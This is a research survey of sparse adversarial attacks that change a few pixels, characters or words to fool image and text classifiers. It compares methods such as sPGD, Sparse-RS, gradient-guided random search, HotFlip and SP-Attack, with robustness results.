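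PGD0 does work within a fixed budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack under L∞ and L2 limits. PGD takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result back to the nearest permitted input. For an L0 limit, finding the nearest permitted input turns out to be simple. If x is a pixel's original value, y its value after the step and z the value y clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the attack calculates

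gain = (y − x)² − (y − z)²,

adding up the three colours in a colour image. It keeps the k pixels with the largest gains, at their clipped values, and restores all the others.

Suppose an attack may change only one pixel of a grey image, whose values run from 0 to 1. The step moves pixel A from 0.5 to 0.9 and pixel B from 0.9 to 1.4, which is clipped to 1. A pixel's gain is the square of its step minus the square of the amount clipped, which is 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 for B. The attack therefore keeps the change to A, even though the step pushed B further.

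PGD0 tends to get stuck because it returns discarded pixels to their original colours after every step. To enter the set later, a discarded pixel has only one step in which to displace a pixel that may already have moved as far as it can.

### Separating positions from colours

Zhong and Liu avoid this problem in their white-box attack, Sparse-PGD (sPGD), by storing positions and colours separately. They write the change to the image as

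change = p × m,

where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 for each of the k pixels in use and a 0 for the rest. A pixel outside the mask keeps its proposed colour, ready for use if the pixel comes in later.

The mask can't move gradually, so the attack also gives every pixel a continuous score, and the k pixels with the highest scores make up the mask. Each iteration has three steps:

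1. Move the proposed colours a fixed distance in the direction that raises the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is.
2. Raise or lower each pixel's score according to the gradient's estimate of how much the loss would rise if the pixel's proposed change counted for more.
3. Rebuild the mask from the k highest scores. If it has stayed the same for three iterations without success, replace all the scores with random ones.

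The first step has two versions. The "projected" version updates only the colours inside the mask, which improves the current set of pixels. The "unprojected" version updates all the colours, which also prepares other pixels for use. Neither version is better on every network, so Zhong and Liu run both.

sPGD moves to each new candidate whether or not it is better than the last. It therefore depends on the gradient pointing the right way.

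### Random search

An attack can instead test changes directly. CornerSearch, a black-box attack that Croce and Hein published with PGD0, tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel and ranks the changes by how close each brings the network to a mistake. It then tests random combinations of the top N changes, choosing the i-th with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, each draw has about a 2% chance of picking the top change and a 0.01% chance of picking the last. The ranking alone takes 401,408 queries on a 224 by 224 photograph, and changes that work well individually may not work well together.

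Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the ranking. Their black-box attack works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours and replace them with the same number of other random pixels, again in random extreme colours.
3. Query the network. If the margin has fallen, keep the new set. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
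4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

For example, if Sparse-RS is allowed to change 20 pixels and starts by swapping 80% of them, it swaps 16 pixels at first and one or two near the end.

This simple method beat attacks with full access to the network. On ImageNet photographs with 50 changed pixels, it raised the error rate of a VGG network to 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for PGD0 and 42.6% for a version of JSMA. These rates include images that the network misclassified from the start. With 150 pixels, the method changed the network's answer on every image originally classified correctly, using a median of only 25 queries.

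Random search isn't always stronger than sPGD, so Zhong and Liu combined them in sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of sPGD, then the projected version on the images that are still classified correctly, and finally Sparse-RS on the images that withstand both. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations, and an image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds. Sparse-AutoAttack became the standard test for pixel attacks.

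### How wrong the gradient can be

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, examines why this task takes three attacks. It treats all three as the same kind of search, in which each step proposes a new set of pixels and colours and a rule determines whether to move to it. sPGD uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only improvements. The paper's Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) combines the better part of each method by using the gradient to make proposals and accepting only improvements.

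The reason for checking every proposal is a bound on how far the gradient's prediction can be off when one pixel changes:

|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λ × C / 2.

C is the number of colour channels, normally 3, and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient at this pixel can change as its colour changes. The prediction assumes a constant gradient, but the gradient can differ from its starting value by up to λ times the distance from the old colour. Adding up this difference over a colour change of length d gives a total error of at most λd²/2. With three channels, each of which can change by at most 1, d² is at most 3.

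Suppose the gradient predicts that a new colour will lower the margin by 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.15, so the margin must fall. If λ is 0.5, the error can reach 0.75, so the true effect could range from a fall of 1.05 to a rise of 0.45.

This is much less of a problem for an attack with the common L∞ limit of 8/255. Such an attack changes each colour value by about 1/32 of its full range, which divides the predicted effect by about 32 but the bound on the error by about 1,000.

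The paper doesn't estimate λ, and the gradients of many networks change abruptly rather than gradually, so the bound can explain why predictions fail but can't show how often they do. To measure this, the researchers paused a search partway through its first 1,000 steps, made every possible one-pixel addition in the colour indicated by the gradient, and compared the results with the predictions.

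The predictions correlated only weakly with the actual effects on nine attack-resistant CIFAR-10 models and were nearly useless on five ImageNet models. On three other CIFAR-10 models (an ordinary network and two trained to resist sPGD), the correlations were negative, from −0.09 to −0.29.

On some models, the pixels with the largest predicted effect were the worst ones to change. For one attack-resistant ImageNet network, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average but raised it by 0.020, while pixels in the bottom 90% raised it by only 0.003. Always picking the pixel with the largest predicted effect would have worked worse on this network than picking pixels at random.

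The gradient was more useful for two other decisions, choosing a pixel's colour and choosing which pixels to remove from the current set. The gradient's choice among the eight extreme colours was the best one 26% to 36% of the time on the nine resistant CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. On the four attack-resistant ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one.

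### The five rules of GRS

GRS turns these measurements into five rules:

1. **Accept a swap only if it lowers the true margin.** The gradient plays no part in this decision.
2. **Favour promising pixels when adding, but only loosely.** GRS draws each new pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's predicted effect in standard deviations above the average and T is a "temperature" of 4. A pixel four standard deviations above average is then about 2.7 times as likely to come up as an average pixel. At a temperature of 1 it would be 55 times as likely.
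3. **Follow the gradient more closely when removing.** GRS uses the same formula with a temperature of 1 to favour the pixels that seem to contribute least.
4. **Set each new pixel's colour from the sign of the gradient.** Each colour value goes to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient predicts will lower the margin. GRS never adjusts the colour afterwards.
5. **Don't propose the same pixel twice until a swap succeeds.** The gradient stays the same after a rejected swap, so the search would otherwise keep drawing the same few favourites. If the search runs out of pixels to propose, it clears the list.

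The second and fifth rules matter most when a few pixels have extreme gradients. On the attack-resistant convolutional networks for ImageNet, a temperature of 2 or less would in effect restrict the draw to between one and three of the 50,126 available pixels. When the researchers used a temperature of 1 for additions on two of these networks, 13.0% and 11.0% of images survived the attack, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at a temperature of 4.

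Like Sparse-RS, GRS starts with k random pixels and swaps fewer of them as it goes on. Each step runs the network once and calculates one gradient, so unlike Sparse-RS, GRS only works when the attacker has access to the model's internals.

### Why it pays to keep only improvements

A simplified case shows how much depends on the first rule. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the attack has a budget of 20 pixels. Fifty of the image's pixels are helpful, each lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once its set contains at least 10 of them. Assume that the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful.

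A search that accepts every step is then just looking at one uninformed set after another. A random set of 20 contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains 10 or more is at most

(number of ways to choose 10 of the 20) × (50/1,024)^10 = 184,756 × 7.7 × 10^−14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−8,

or about once in 70 million steps. This is an upper limit, and an exact count gives about once in 250 million. Within the usual 10,000 steps, the search would succeed on about one image in 25,000.

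Now suppose that the search swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. If its set contains j helpful pixels, a swap is an improvement when it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which has a probability of

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

When the set contains no helpful pixels, each step has about a 5% chance of improving it, so the first improvement takes around 20 steps. With nine helpful pixels, the chance is about 2.2%, and the last improvement takes around 45 steps. All ten improvements take about 300 steps in total. The search keeps each helpful pixel it finds, so it never has to find all 10 at once.

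Real pixels aren't equally helpful, and their effects don't simply add up. But the simplification isn't far off for single swaps. In the paper's measurements, the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the separate effects of the addition and the removal.

The ablation, in which the researchers changed one part of GRS at a time, agrees with the example. When GRS accepted every candidate, between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points more of the test images survived the attack, depending on the model. No other change mattered nearly as much. On five CIFAR-10 settings, giving new pixels random colours cost 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels uniformly at random cost 0.5 to 1.3. Even removing the gradient altogether cost only 1.3 to 5.9 points, while accepting every candidate cost 11.5 to 29.2 on the same settings. (The tests of colours, pixel choice and gradient removal used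 an earlier version of GRS that performs equally well on CIFAR-10.)

GRS largely replaces sparse-AutoAttack, the three-part test. It was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it on 17 of 18 combinations of model and budget, and significantly stronger on eight. It also needs less than half the computation that sparse-AutoAttack can require. Sparse-AutoAttack was clearly better on one CIFAR-10 model, where it left 4.7% of images correctly classified and GRS left 6.4%.

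On a network trained to resist sPGD, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, even though the gradient's rankings were worse than chance and its choice of colour was no better than chance. This result remains unexplained, but measurements of single changes evidently don't capture all the ways the gradient helps over a whole search.

### A weak search makes a model look robust

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, and a weak search can leave it far too high. Zhong and Liu ran several attacks that could change up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 networks trained on attacked images to resist attacks. The figures below are the robust accuracy of two networks, one trained on images from PGD0 and the other on images from an attack with an L1 limit.

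| Attack | Network trained against PGD0 | Network trained against L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| SparseFool | 85.1% | 65.4% |
| PGD0 | 61.1% | 39.8% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 37.9% | 18.8% |
| sPGD, projected | 27.3% | 17.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 4.9% | 25.0% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 4.5% | 16.9% |

With 20-pixel changes, SparseFool almost never fools the network trained against PGD0, but sparse-AutoAttack fools it on nearly every image. A weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order. This network looks 21 points more robust than the other one under PGD0, but is 12 points less robust under sparse-AutoAttack. Part of the reason must be that the network was trained on PGD0's attacks. A defence needs testing with attacks that it wasn't trained on, including at least one that doesn't use gradients.

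Even the best current searches miss many successful attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a vision transformer on ImageNet with 50 changed pixels. Robust accuracy was 28.4% under sparse-AutoAttack and 26.4% under GRS, but 23.4% of the images survived both. The starting set also matters. On nine of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, two runs of 10,000 steps from different random starts broke more images than a single run of 23,000 steps, so some images survive a single run only because of where the search started.

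## How many pixels does it take to break current image classifiers?

Changing five pixels is enough to break an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every image. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it takes about 50 pixels, a thousandth of the image. The best figures come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which tests Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). The figures are for robust accuracy, so images that the network misclassified before the attack also count as errors.

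| Ordinary network | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Robust accuracy under GRS | Surviving both GRS and sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 | 0.29% | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| | 5 | 0.49% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| | 8 | 0.78% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| | 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| | 50 | 0.10% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| | 100 | 0.20% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

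The rows for three and eight pixels come from an earlier version of GRS. The last column is the better estimate, since an image that either attack breaks is not robust. With 1,000 or 2,000 images per row, sampling error is about one percentage point either way at 6.0% and a little over two at 17.2%.

A similar ResNet-18 that Zhong and Liu trained classifies 93.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changing five pixels therefore makes such a network misclassify roughly 94% of the images it would otherwise get right. In Hyperparticle's tests, five-pixel attacks on a ResNet succeeded 79% of the time using differential evolution, the search method behind the original one-pixel attack, so some of the difference probably comes from better searching. The attacks are more current than the networks, since the ResNet design is about ten years old.

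Attacks can also work when the changed pixels are grouped together. Zhong and Liu restricted the changes to fixed shapes. One 5 by 5 square reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 1.7%, as did two 3 by 3 squares, while twenty freely placed pixels reduced it to 0.0%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 200 freely placed pixels (0.4% of the image) reduced a ResNet-34's accuracy from 83.0% to 0.0%, and two 10 by 10 squares reduced it to 4.0%.

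Zhong and Liu also attacked a classifier of German traffic signs. Changing 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the image, cut its accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%. The original pictures ranged from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, and they resized them all to 224 by 224. This enlarged many of the pictures, so the attack could change areas smaller than one original pixel, which someone tampering with the camera's output could not do.

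### Networks trained to resist small changes everywhere

Most work on robustness trains networks against small changes to every pixel, under an L∞ or L2 limit. The GRS tests included nine such networks for CIFAR-10. With 20 pixels changed, they kept between 3.1% and 11.8% robust accuracy. Set beside the ordinary network's 6.0%, this looks as if the training achieved nothing, but the ordinary network faced only five changed pixels. At equal budgets the picture is quite different:

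| Pixels changed (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary network | An L∞-trained network | An L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 45.2% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 32.1% |
| 15 | at most 0.1% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| 20 | at most 0.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| 30 | at most 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The L2-trained network does about as well against 20-pixel attacks as the ordinary one does against five-pixel attacks. So this training roughly quadruples the number of pixels an attacker needs, but the gain disappears by 30 pixels, or 3% of the image. Claiming that one model is more robust than another to few-pixel attacks requires testing both with the same pixel budget, and preferably with several budgets.

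On ImageNet the gain is smaller for convolutional networks and much larger for the one transformer in the test, XCiT-S12.

| ImageNet network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| L∞-trained ResNet-18 | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| L∞-trained ResNet-50, first version | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| L∞-trained ResNet-50, second version | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
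| L∞-trained XCiT-S12 | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

At 20 pixels, two of the L∞-trained networks score below the ordinary one, partly because they make more mistakes on unaltered images. The second ResNet-50 gets only 55.6% of unaltered images right, and it still gets about 30% of those right after 20 pixels are changed. An ordinary ResNet-50 usually gets about 76% of unaltered images right, which makes that rate about 23%. For XCiT, the figures are 72.3% and about 62%.

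The tests can't show whether XCiT's result is due to its being a transformer, because they didn't include an XCiT without L∞ training or a second transformer on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an L∞-trained XCiT kept 8.5% at 20 pixels, more than the other four L∞-trained networks but less than an L2-trained convolutional network, which kept 11.8%.

### Why the protection carries over only in part

Changing one pixel from black to white is far outside what most of these networks were trained on. On CIFAR-10, the change is about 32 times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. Its L2 distance is √3, or about 1.73, which is about three and a half times the usual limit of 0.5.

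Some networks are trained under an L1 limit instead. Changing a pixel from black to white has an L1 distance of 3, and the L1-trained networks that Zhong and Liu tested had a limit of 12, so their training range includes every possible change to four pixels. They were the most resistant of the networks not trained on few-pixel attacks. Under sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels, two of them kept 16.8% and 16.9% accuracy, compared with 5.3% to 6.7% for L∞ training and 4.9% to 14.1% for L2 training. Zhong and Liu suggest that this is because L1 is the closest convex stand-in for L0, and L1 attacks produce fairly sparse changes.

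A linear classifier suggests why the three kinds of training differ. Ignoring the limits of the colour range, the most that an attacker with limit ε can lower its margin is

- ε × the sum of the absolute weights, under an L∞ limit;
- ε × the square root of the sum of squared weights, under an L2 limit;
- ε × the largest absolute weight, under an L1 limit.

Training against an attack reduces the corresponding quantity relative to the margin. A few-pixel attack exploits the largest weights, so protection against it depends on how strongly that quantity penalises a few large weights. In the earlier example of 1,000 weights of size 0.02, raising one weight to 0.6 increases the sum by 3%, the root of the sum of squares by 38%, and the largest weight by a factor of 30. L∞ training, which reduces the sum, therefore penalises only slightly the one weight that makes a single-feature attack possible.

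The same reasoning explains why the protection depends so much on the budget. If a linear classifier only just withstands a shift of 8/255 in every value, its margin is about 3.1% of the sum of its weights. An attacker who can move each value across its full range needs to change pixels that hold more than 3.1% of the total weight. If the weights are evenly spread, that takes 33 of the 1,024 pixels. Twenty pixels are enough if their weights average 1.6 times the overall mean, which is a mild requirement, but five pixels need weights that average 6.4 times the mean.

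Deep networks aren't linear, so this is a rough guide at best, but the measurements somewhat support it. The GRS tests contain two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. The networks in each pair have the same architecture and general training method, but one was L∞-trained and the other L2-trained. The L2-trained network did better in both pairs, with 7.5% to 3.1% in one and 6.4% to 5.0% in the other. The second gap is small enough to be mostly chance.

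How much each pixel may change also matters. Zhong and Liu ran an attack on the 100-class ImageNet subset that could change only the 208 pixels in a small circle, and each colour value only by a set amount. The ordinary network kept 8.8% robust accuracy when that amount was 64/255 and 44.2% when it was 8/255. Few-pixel attacks owe much of their strength to large changes in each pixel, which L∞ training never covers.

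### The smallest number of changes

Testing with a fixed budget shows how many images break, but not how close the others came to breaking. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) instead measured how few changes their attack needed on each image. The median was 5 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Medians were between 10 and 15 for seven networks trained against L∞ or L2 changes, and 20 and 32 for two L1-trained networks.

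These numbers are counts of colour values, not pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three per pixel, so five of them may belong to anything from two to five pixels. Heshmati and colleagues argue for counting pixels instead. The choice also affects the search, because an attack that minimises the number of changed colour values does not favour changing all three in the same pixel. Its results therefore overstate how many pixels an attacker needs to change.

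The medians are also only upper bounds. In the GRS researchers' tests on the nine L∞- and L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, sigma-zero with a budget of 20 pixels failed on 19% to 37% of images, while GRS failed on 3% to 12%.

Among the L∞-trained networks, the standard L∞ score did not predict the median. Four of them had robust accuracies of 51.6%, 52.5%, 59.5% and 63.9% on the L∞ test, and their medians were 10, 13, 11 and 11 pixels, respectively. Four networks are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a developer who picked the one with the best L∞ score would not have got the one most robust to sparse changes.

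The ImageNet medians are harder to interpret because Cinà and colleagues count an image that was already misclassified as needing zero changes. An ordinary ResNet-18 had a median of 5 out of 150,528 colour values, and one L∞-trained network had a median of 3. The lower median doesn't necessarily mean the second network is easier to fool. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 62.6%, so about 37% of the images count as zero, and the median falls on an image that is easier to break than about four-fifths of those it classifies correctly. Two other networks had a median of 0, so at least half of the test images were misclassified before the attack. This is hard to reconcile with their listed accuracies of 55.6% and 64.0%, so either the 1,000 test images were unusually hard for them or a listing is wrong. XCiT-S12 was again the most resistant, with a median of 23.

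### Does a change found on one network fool another?

An attacker without access to a network could search for a change on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. Zhong and Liu tested this with 20 changed pixels on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Found on VGG-11, tried on VGG-11 | Found on VGG-11, tried on ResNet-18 | Found on ResNet-18, tried on ResNet-18 | Found on ResNet-18, tried on VGG-11 |
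|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 53.9% | 28.4% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
| sPGD, projected | 58.0% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 64.9% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

Success rates on the second network, VGG-11, seem high at 28% to 57%, but the attacks were unusually weak on ResNet-18, the network they were designed for. They succeeded there only 33% to 53% of the time, whereas in the paper's main experiments each of the three broke an ordinary ResNet-18 on essentially every image at 20 pixels. The transfer test must have used quite different settings. In two of the three cases, changes found on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-11 more often than they fooled ResNet-18.

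One explanation is that VGG-11 is so fragile that 20 pixels in extreme colours would often fool it wherever they were. A control with randomly chosen pixels would settle this, but the comparison has none. The figures show that an attacker with a substitute network can often succeed by changing 20 pixels, but not how much of that success comes from weaknesses the two networks share.

There is even less evidence for attacks that make fewer changes. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attack found using VGG-16 changed four colour values in a picture of a panda, and VGG-19 then classified it as a mink with 97.9% confidence. A rival attack changed 425 values in the same picture, and VGG-19 still recognised the panda. However, this is a single picture chosen as an illustration, and VGG-16 and VGG-19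 have nearly identical designs that differ by three layers.

### Vision-language models, segmentation and object detection

Nobody has published a curve of accuracy against pixel budget for vision-language models that is comparable to the tables above. The nearest work is *XSPA* (2026), which attacks four CLIP-style image encoders and six larger models built to caption images or answer questions about them. It fixes the changed pixels in an X shape and optimises only their colours, while trying to keep the change hard to see. The attack still causes substantial errors in classification, captioning and question answering, even though position is the most valuable choice a few-pixel attacker has. However, an X takes more than a few pixels, since two one-pixel-wide diagonals across a 224 by 224 image contain 448.

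Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel of an image, so an attacker has to flip thousands of answers instead of one. Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, attacked four of them using only the predicted labels and about 1,000 queries per image. They measured the damage by mean intersection over union, which is 1 when the predicted regions match the true ones exactly and 0 when they don't overlap at all. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the results were:

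| Segmentation model | Type | Before the attack | After the attack | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Convolutional | 0.793 | 0.057 | 3.53% |
| DeepLabv3 | Convolutional | 0.798 | 0.101 | 3.33% |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 0.802 | 0.341 | 3.96% |
| SETR | Transformer | 0.780 | 0.481 | 3.89% |

In a street scene at the full Cityscapes resolution of 2,048 by 1,024, 3.33% is about 70,000 pixels. These attacks are sparse because they leave most of the image unchanged, but they are weak evidence of what changing five or 50 pixels could do. The transformers held up better here too, and on a second dataset, ADE20K. That fits the XCiT result, though an attack limited to 1,000 queries and no gradients may just have had more trouble finding the transformers' weak points.

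Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them, have no established few-pixel benchmark. Song and colleagues point out that in detection, as in segmentation, changing another pixel can cause one error but undo another that the attack had already achieved. An attack that counts every changed prediction as progress will count these reversals too, so a detector could look robust merely because the search kept reversing errors it had already caused.

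## How often does changing one word or character change a text classifier's answer?

Changing one word can change BERT's answer on 82% to 94% of the sentences it had classified correctly. BERT is a language model from 2018 that is still a common basis for text classifiers. One well-chosen typo is enough to change the answer on about half of short film reviews. Both rates are far above the 13% to 35% for changing one pixel in small photographs, though one word is also a much larger part of a sentence than one pixel is of an image. The rates fall steeply if the attacker can use only near-synonyms. There appears to be no published one-word rate for the largest current language models.

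### Swapping one character

A gradient describes what happens when an input changes slightly, but a letter can't change slightly. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got round this by using the way a network stores text. Like a categorical field in a record, each character is a row of zeros with a single 1, known as a one-hot row. Replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 from one entry to another, so the estimated rise in the network's loss is

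score = g_P − g_d,

where g_P and g_d are the rates at which the loss rises as the entries for "P" and "d" increase. If g_P is 1.5 and g_d is −0.2, the swap scores 1.7. One run of the network and one gradient calculation give the score of every possible swap. For a text of 250 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is 17,250 swaps. HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of swaps, because all the later characters in the word move along by one place. To combine several changes, it keeps the ten most promising sequences of edits at each step and extends them.

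The attack's best-known examples change one character in a news story. A network that sorted news into four topics labeled a story about Soweto's 100th birthday as World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network label it Science/Technology with 95% confidence. In a story about British politics, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the label from World (75%) to Business (94%).

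HotFlip had to change more than one character in most AG News items. It could change up to 10% of the characters, and it changed 4.18% on average when the wrong class only had to reach 50% confidence. The items average about 43 words, or roughly 250 characters, so a typical successful attack changed around ten characters. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original items and 85.7% on the altered ones.

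Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at how the network represented misspelled words. Changing "talk" to "taln" produced an internal representation closest to those of "tall", "tale" and "tales". Changing "local" to "loral" produced one closest to that of "moral". A network that reads characters computes a representation for any string, and it may represent a typo much as it would a different word.

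BERT, which takes fragments of words as input, has much the same problem. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed one edit per review: dropping a letter, adding one, swapping two neighbouring letters, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They edited only words of at least four letters, never changed the first or last letter, and excluded very common words such as "the". For each review, they tried the permitted edits until one made the classifier wrong or none were left. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, so a single typo changed the label of 49% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

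A network that looks up whole words was less vulnerable than BERT. It turns nearly every misspelling into the same "unknown word" symbol, so an attacker can do little more than effectively remove a word from the input. With BERT, each typo can produce a different sequence of word fragments, which gives the attacker many more inputs to try. Adding a separate word-recognition network that guesses the intended words before they reach BERT raised accuracy under attack back to 75%.

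*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) dropped the restrictions on where edits may go. Its attack, Charmer, makes the most damaging single edit it can find, then repeats. It flipped a BERT classifier's answer on 100% of film reviews, with an average of 1.47 edits. Every success takes at least one edit, so an average of 1.47 means that at least 53% of the reviews needed only one. On a task where BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the average was 1.14 edits, so by the same reasoning at least 86% needed only one. Attacks on AG News again took more edits, 3.68 on average, and succeeded 98.5% of the time.

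### Measuring what each word can do

The most thorough study of one-word changes is by Xu and colleagues, whose count of possible substitutions was mentioned earlier. They began by observing that attacks free to change several words often change just one. CLARE, one of the strongest attacks at the time, fooled BERT on 84.4% of news items, and 38.6% of those successes changed a single word. On film reviews it succeeded 90.0% of the time, and 66.2% of those successes changed a single word. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most successful attacks on three kinds of network that classify misinformation also replaced only one word.

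Xu and colleagues defined two measures. Take N sentences that the classifier gets right and a vocabulary of V words. Let A_ij be 1 if putting word j in place of some word in sentence i makes the classifier wrong, and 0 if word j fails at every position. Then

κ(j) = (1/N) × the sum of A_ij over all sentences i,

ρ = (1/NV) × the sum of (1 − A_ij) over all sentences i and words j.

Kappa (κ) is the share of sentences that a particular word can flip. Rho (ρ) is the share of sentence-word pairs in which the word can't flip the sentence, so a higher value means a more robust classifier. The two are directly related. The sum of (1 − A_ij) over all NV pairs is NV minus the sum of A_ij, and grouping the A_ij by word gives N × κ(j) for each word. Dividing by NV,

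ρ = 1 − (1/V) × the sum of κ(j) over all words j = 1 − the mean of κ.

For example, a test might use four sentences and a vocabulary of five words. One word flips three of the sentences, another flips one, and the other three words flip none. The κ values are 75%, 25%, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 20%, so ρ is 80%. With this same ρ, an attacker's success rate is 100% if the second word flips the sentence that the first can't, and 75% if it flips one of the same three.

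### The exhaustive count

Xu and colleagues measured κ exactly for BERT by trying every word at every position. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews. They report 720 and 415 seconds per sentence, so the test covered about 1,000 sentences from each dataset. The sentences came from the training data, which a classifier usually handles better than new text.

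| BERT, one word replaced | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that 95% of words can flip | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
| Sentences that the top 0.1% of words can flip | up to 38.7% | up to 49.4% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Mean of κ | 9.1% | 16.2% |

Each word in the top 0.1% probably flips at least 38.7% of news sentences. The paper says "as much as" 38.7%, which suggests a maximum, but the word "Linux" alone flips 49%.

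Almost any word can change the classifier's answer on 6.5% of news sentences, probably because it replaces a single word that the answer depended on. Replacing such a word with nearly anything will change the answer. Both κ and ρ count these cases as flips even if the replaced word was "not" or "awful", since neither measure depends on whether the new sentence is fluent or still means the same thing. On film reviews, most of the ten words with the highest κ are negative ones such as "never".

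A ρ of 90.9% means that an attacker, who needs only one word that flips the classifier's answer, has around 1,800 to choose from for the average news sentence. That is 9.1% of the roughly 20,000 words left after Xu and colleagues excluded punctuation and word fragments from BERT's 30,000-entry vocabulary. For the average film review sentence, the number is around 3,200.

These are averages, and the share of words that can flip a sentence probably varies widely, from almost all for some sentences to almost none for others. In principle, a ρ of 90.9% is compatible with any success rate from 9.1% to 100%, with the low end occurring if all the flips are concentrated in a few sentences, so measuring the success rate requires running an attack.

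### The one-word attack

Xu and colleagues' SP-Attack uses κ as a shopping list. It has two stages:

1. **Estimate κ for every word.** For each sentence, the attack masks one position at a time and uses the gradient there to predict which words would do most damage. It tests the best candidates on the classifier and stops after a long run of failures, 512 by default. It then tries words that have flipped many other sentences of the same class.
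2. **Attack with the 50 best words.** For a new sentence, the attack tries these words at every position, which gives about 2,150 candidates for a 43-word news item. It stops once it has found 50 that change the answer, then picks the one that best combines similar meaning with fluency.

As in the strongest pixel attacks, the shortcut uses the gradient only to choose which changes to try, then checks them by running the classifier. Its estimates are close to the exhaustive count, with ρ at 91.5% instead of 90.9% for news and 86.4% instead of 83.8% for reviews. It can only overestimate ρ, because it can miss flips but never counts a false one.

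The first stage needs access to the classifier's internals, but the second doesn't. Xu and colleagues give the example of an insider who calculates the list and leaks it to others. On film reviews, using the list takes about 470 queries per sentence, compared with 1,460 for CLARE.

SP-Attack flipped BERT's answer on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews by changing one word. These rates count only test sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and an attack counted as a success only if the new sentence scored above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. BERT's accuracy under attack was therefore about 16% for news and 6% for reviews. Attacks that could change several words did little better or worse, so for this classifier the number of words an attacker can change hardly matters once the attacker has a good list of words.

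### Does the sentence still mean the same?

An automatic similarity score is a weak check on whether a sentence has kept its meaning, since "a good film" and "a bad film" can score as quite similar. Xu and colleagues therefore had two people judge whether altered sentences still belonged to their original class. For each dataset, they used 100 sentences on which all three attacks they compared had changed the classifier's answer.

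| | News: original label kept | Film reviews: original label kept |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% |
| SP-Attack | 87% | 93% |

Multiplying these shares by the success rates suggests that the attack flips the classifier's answer without changing the correct label for about 72% of news sentences and 87% of review sentences. This estimate is rough because the raters saw sentences that all three attacks could flip, which may not be typical.

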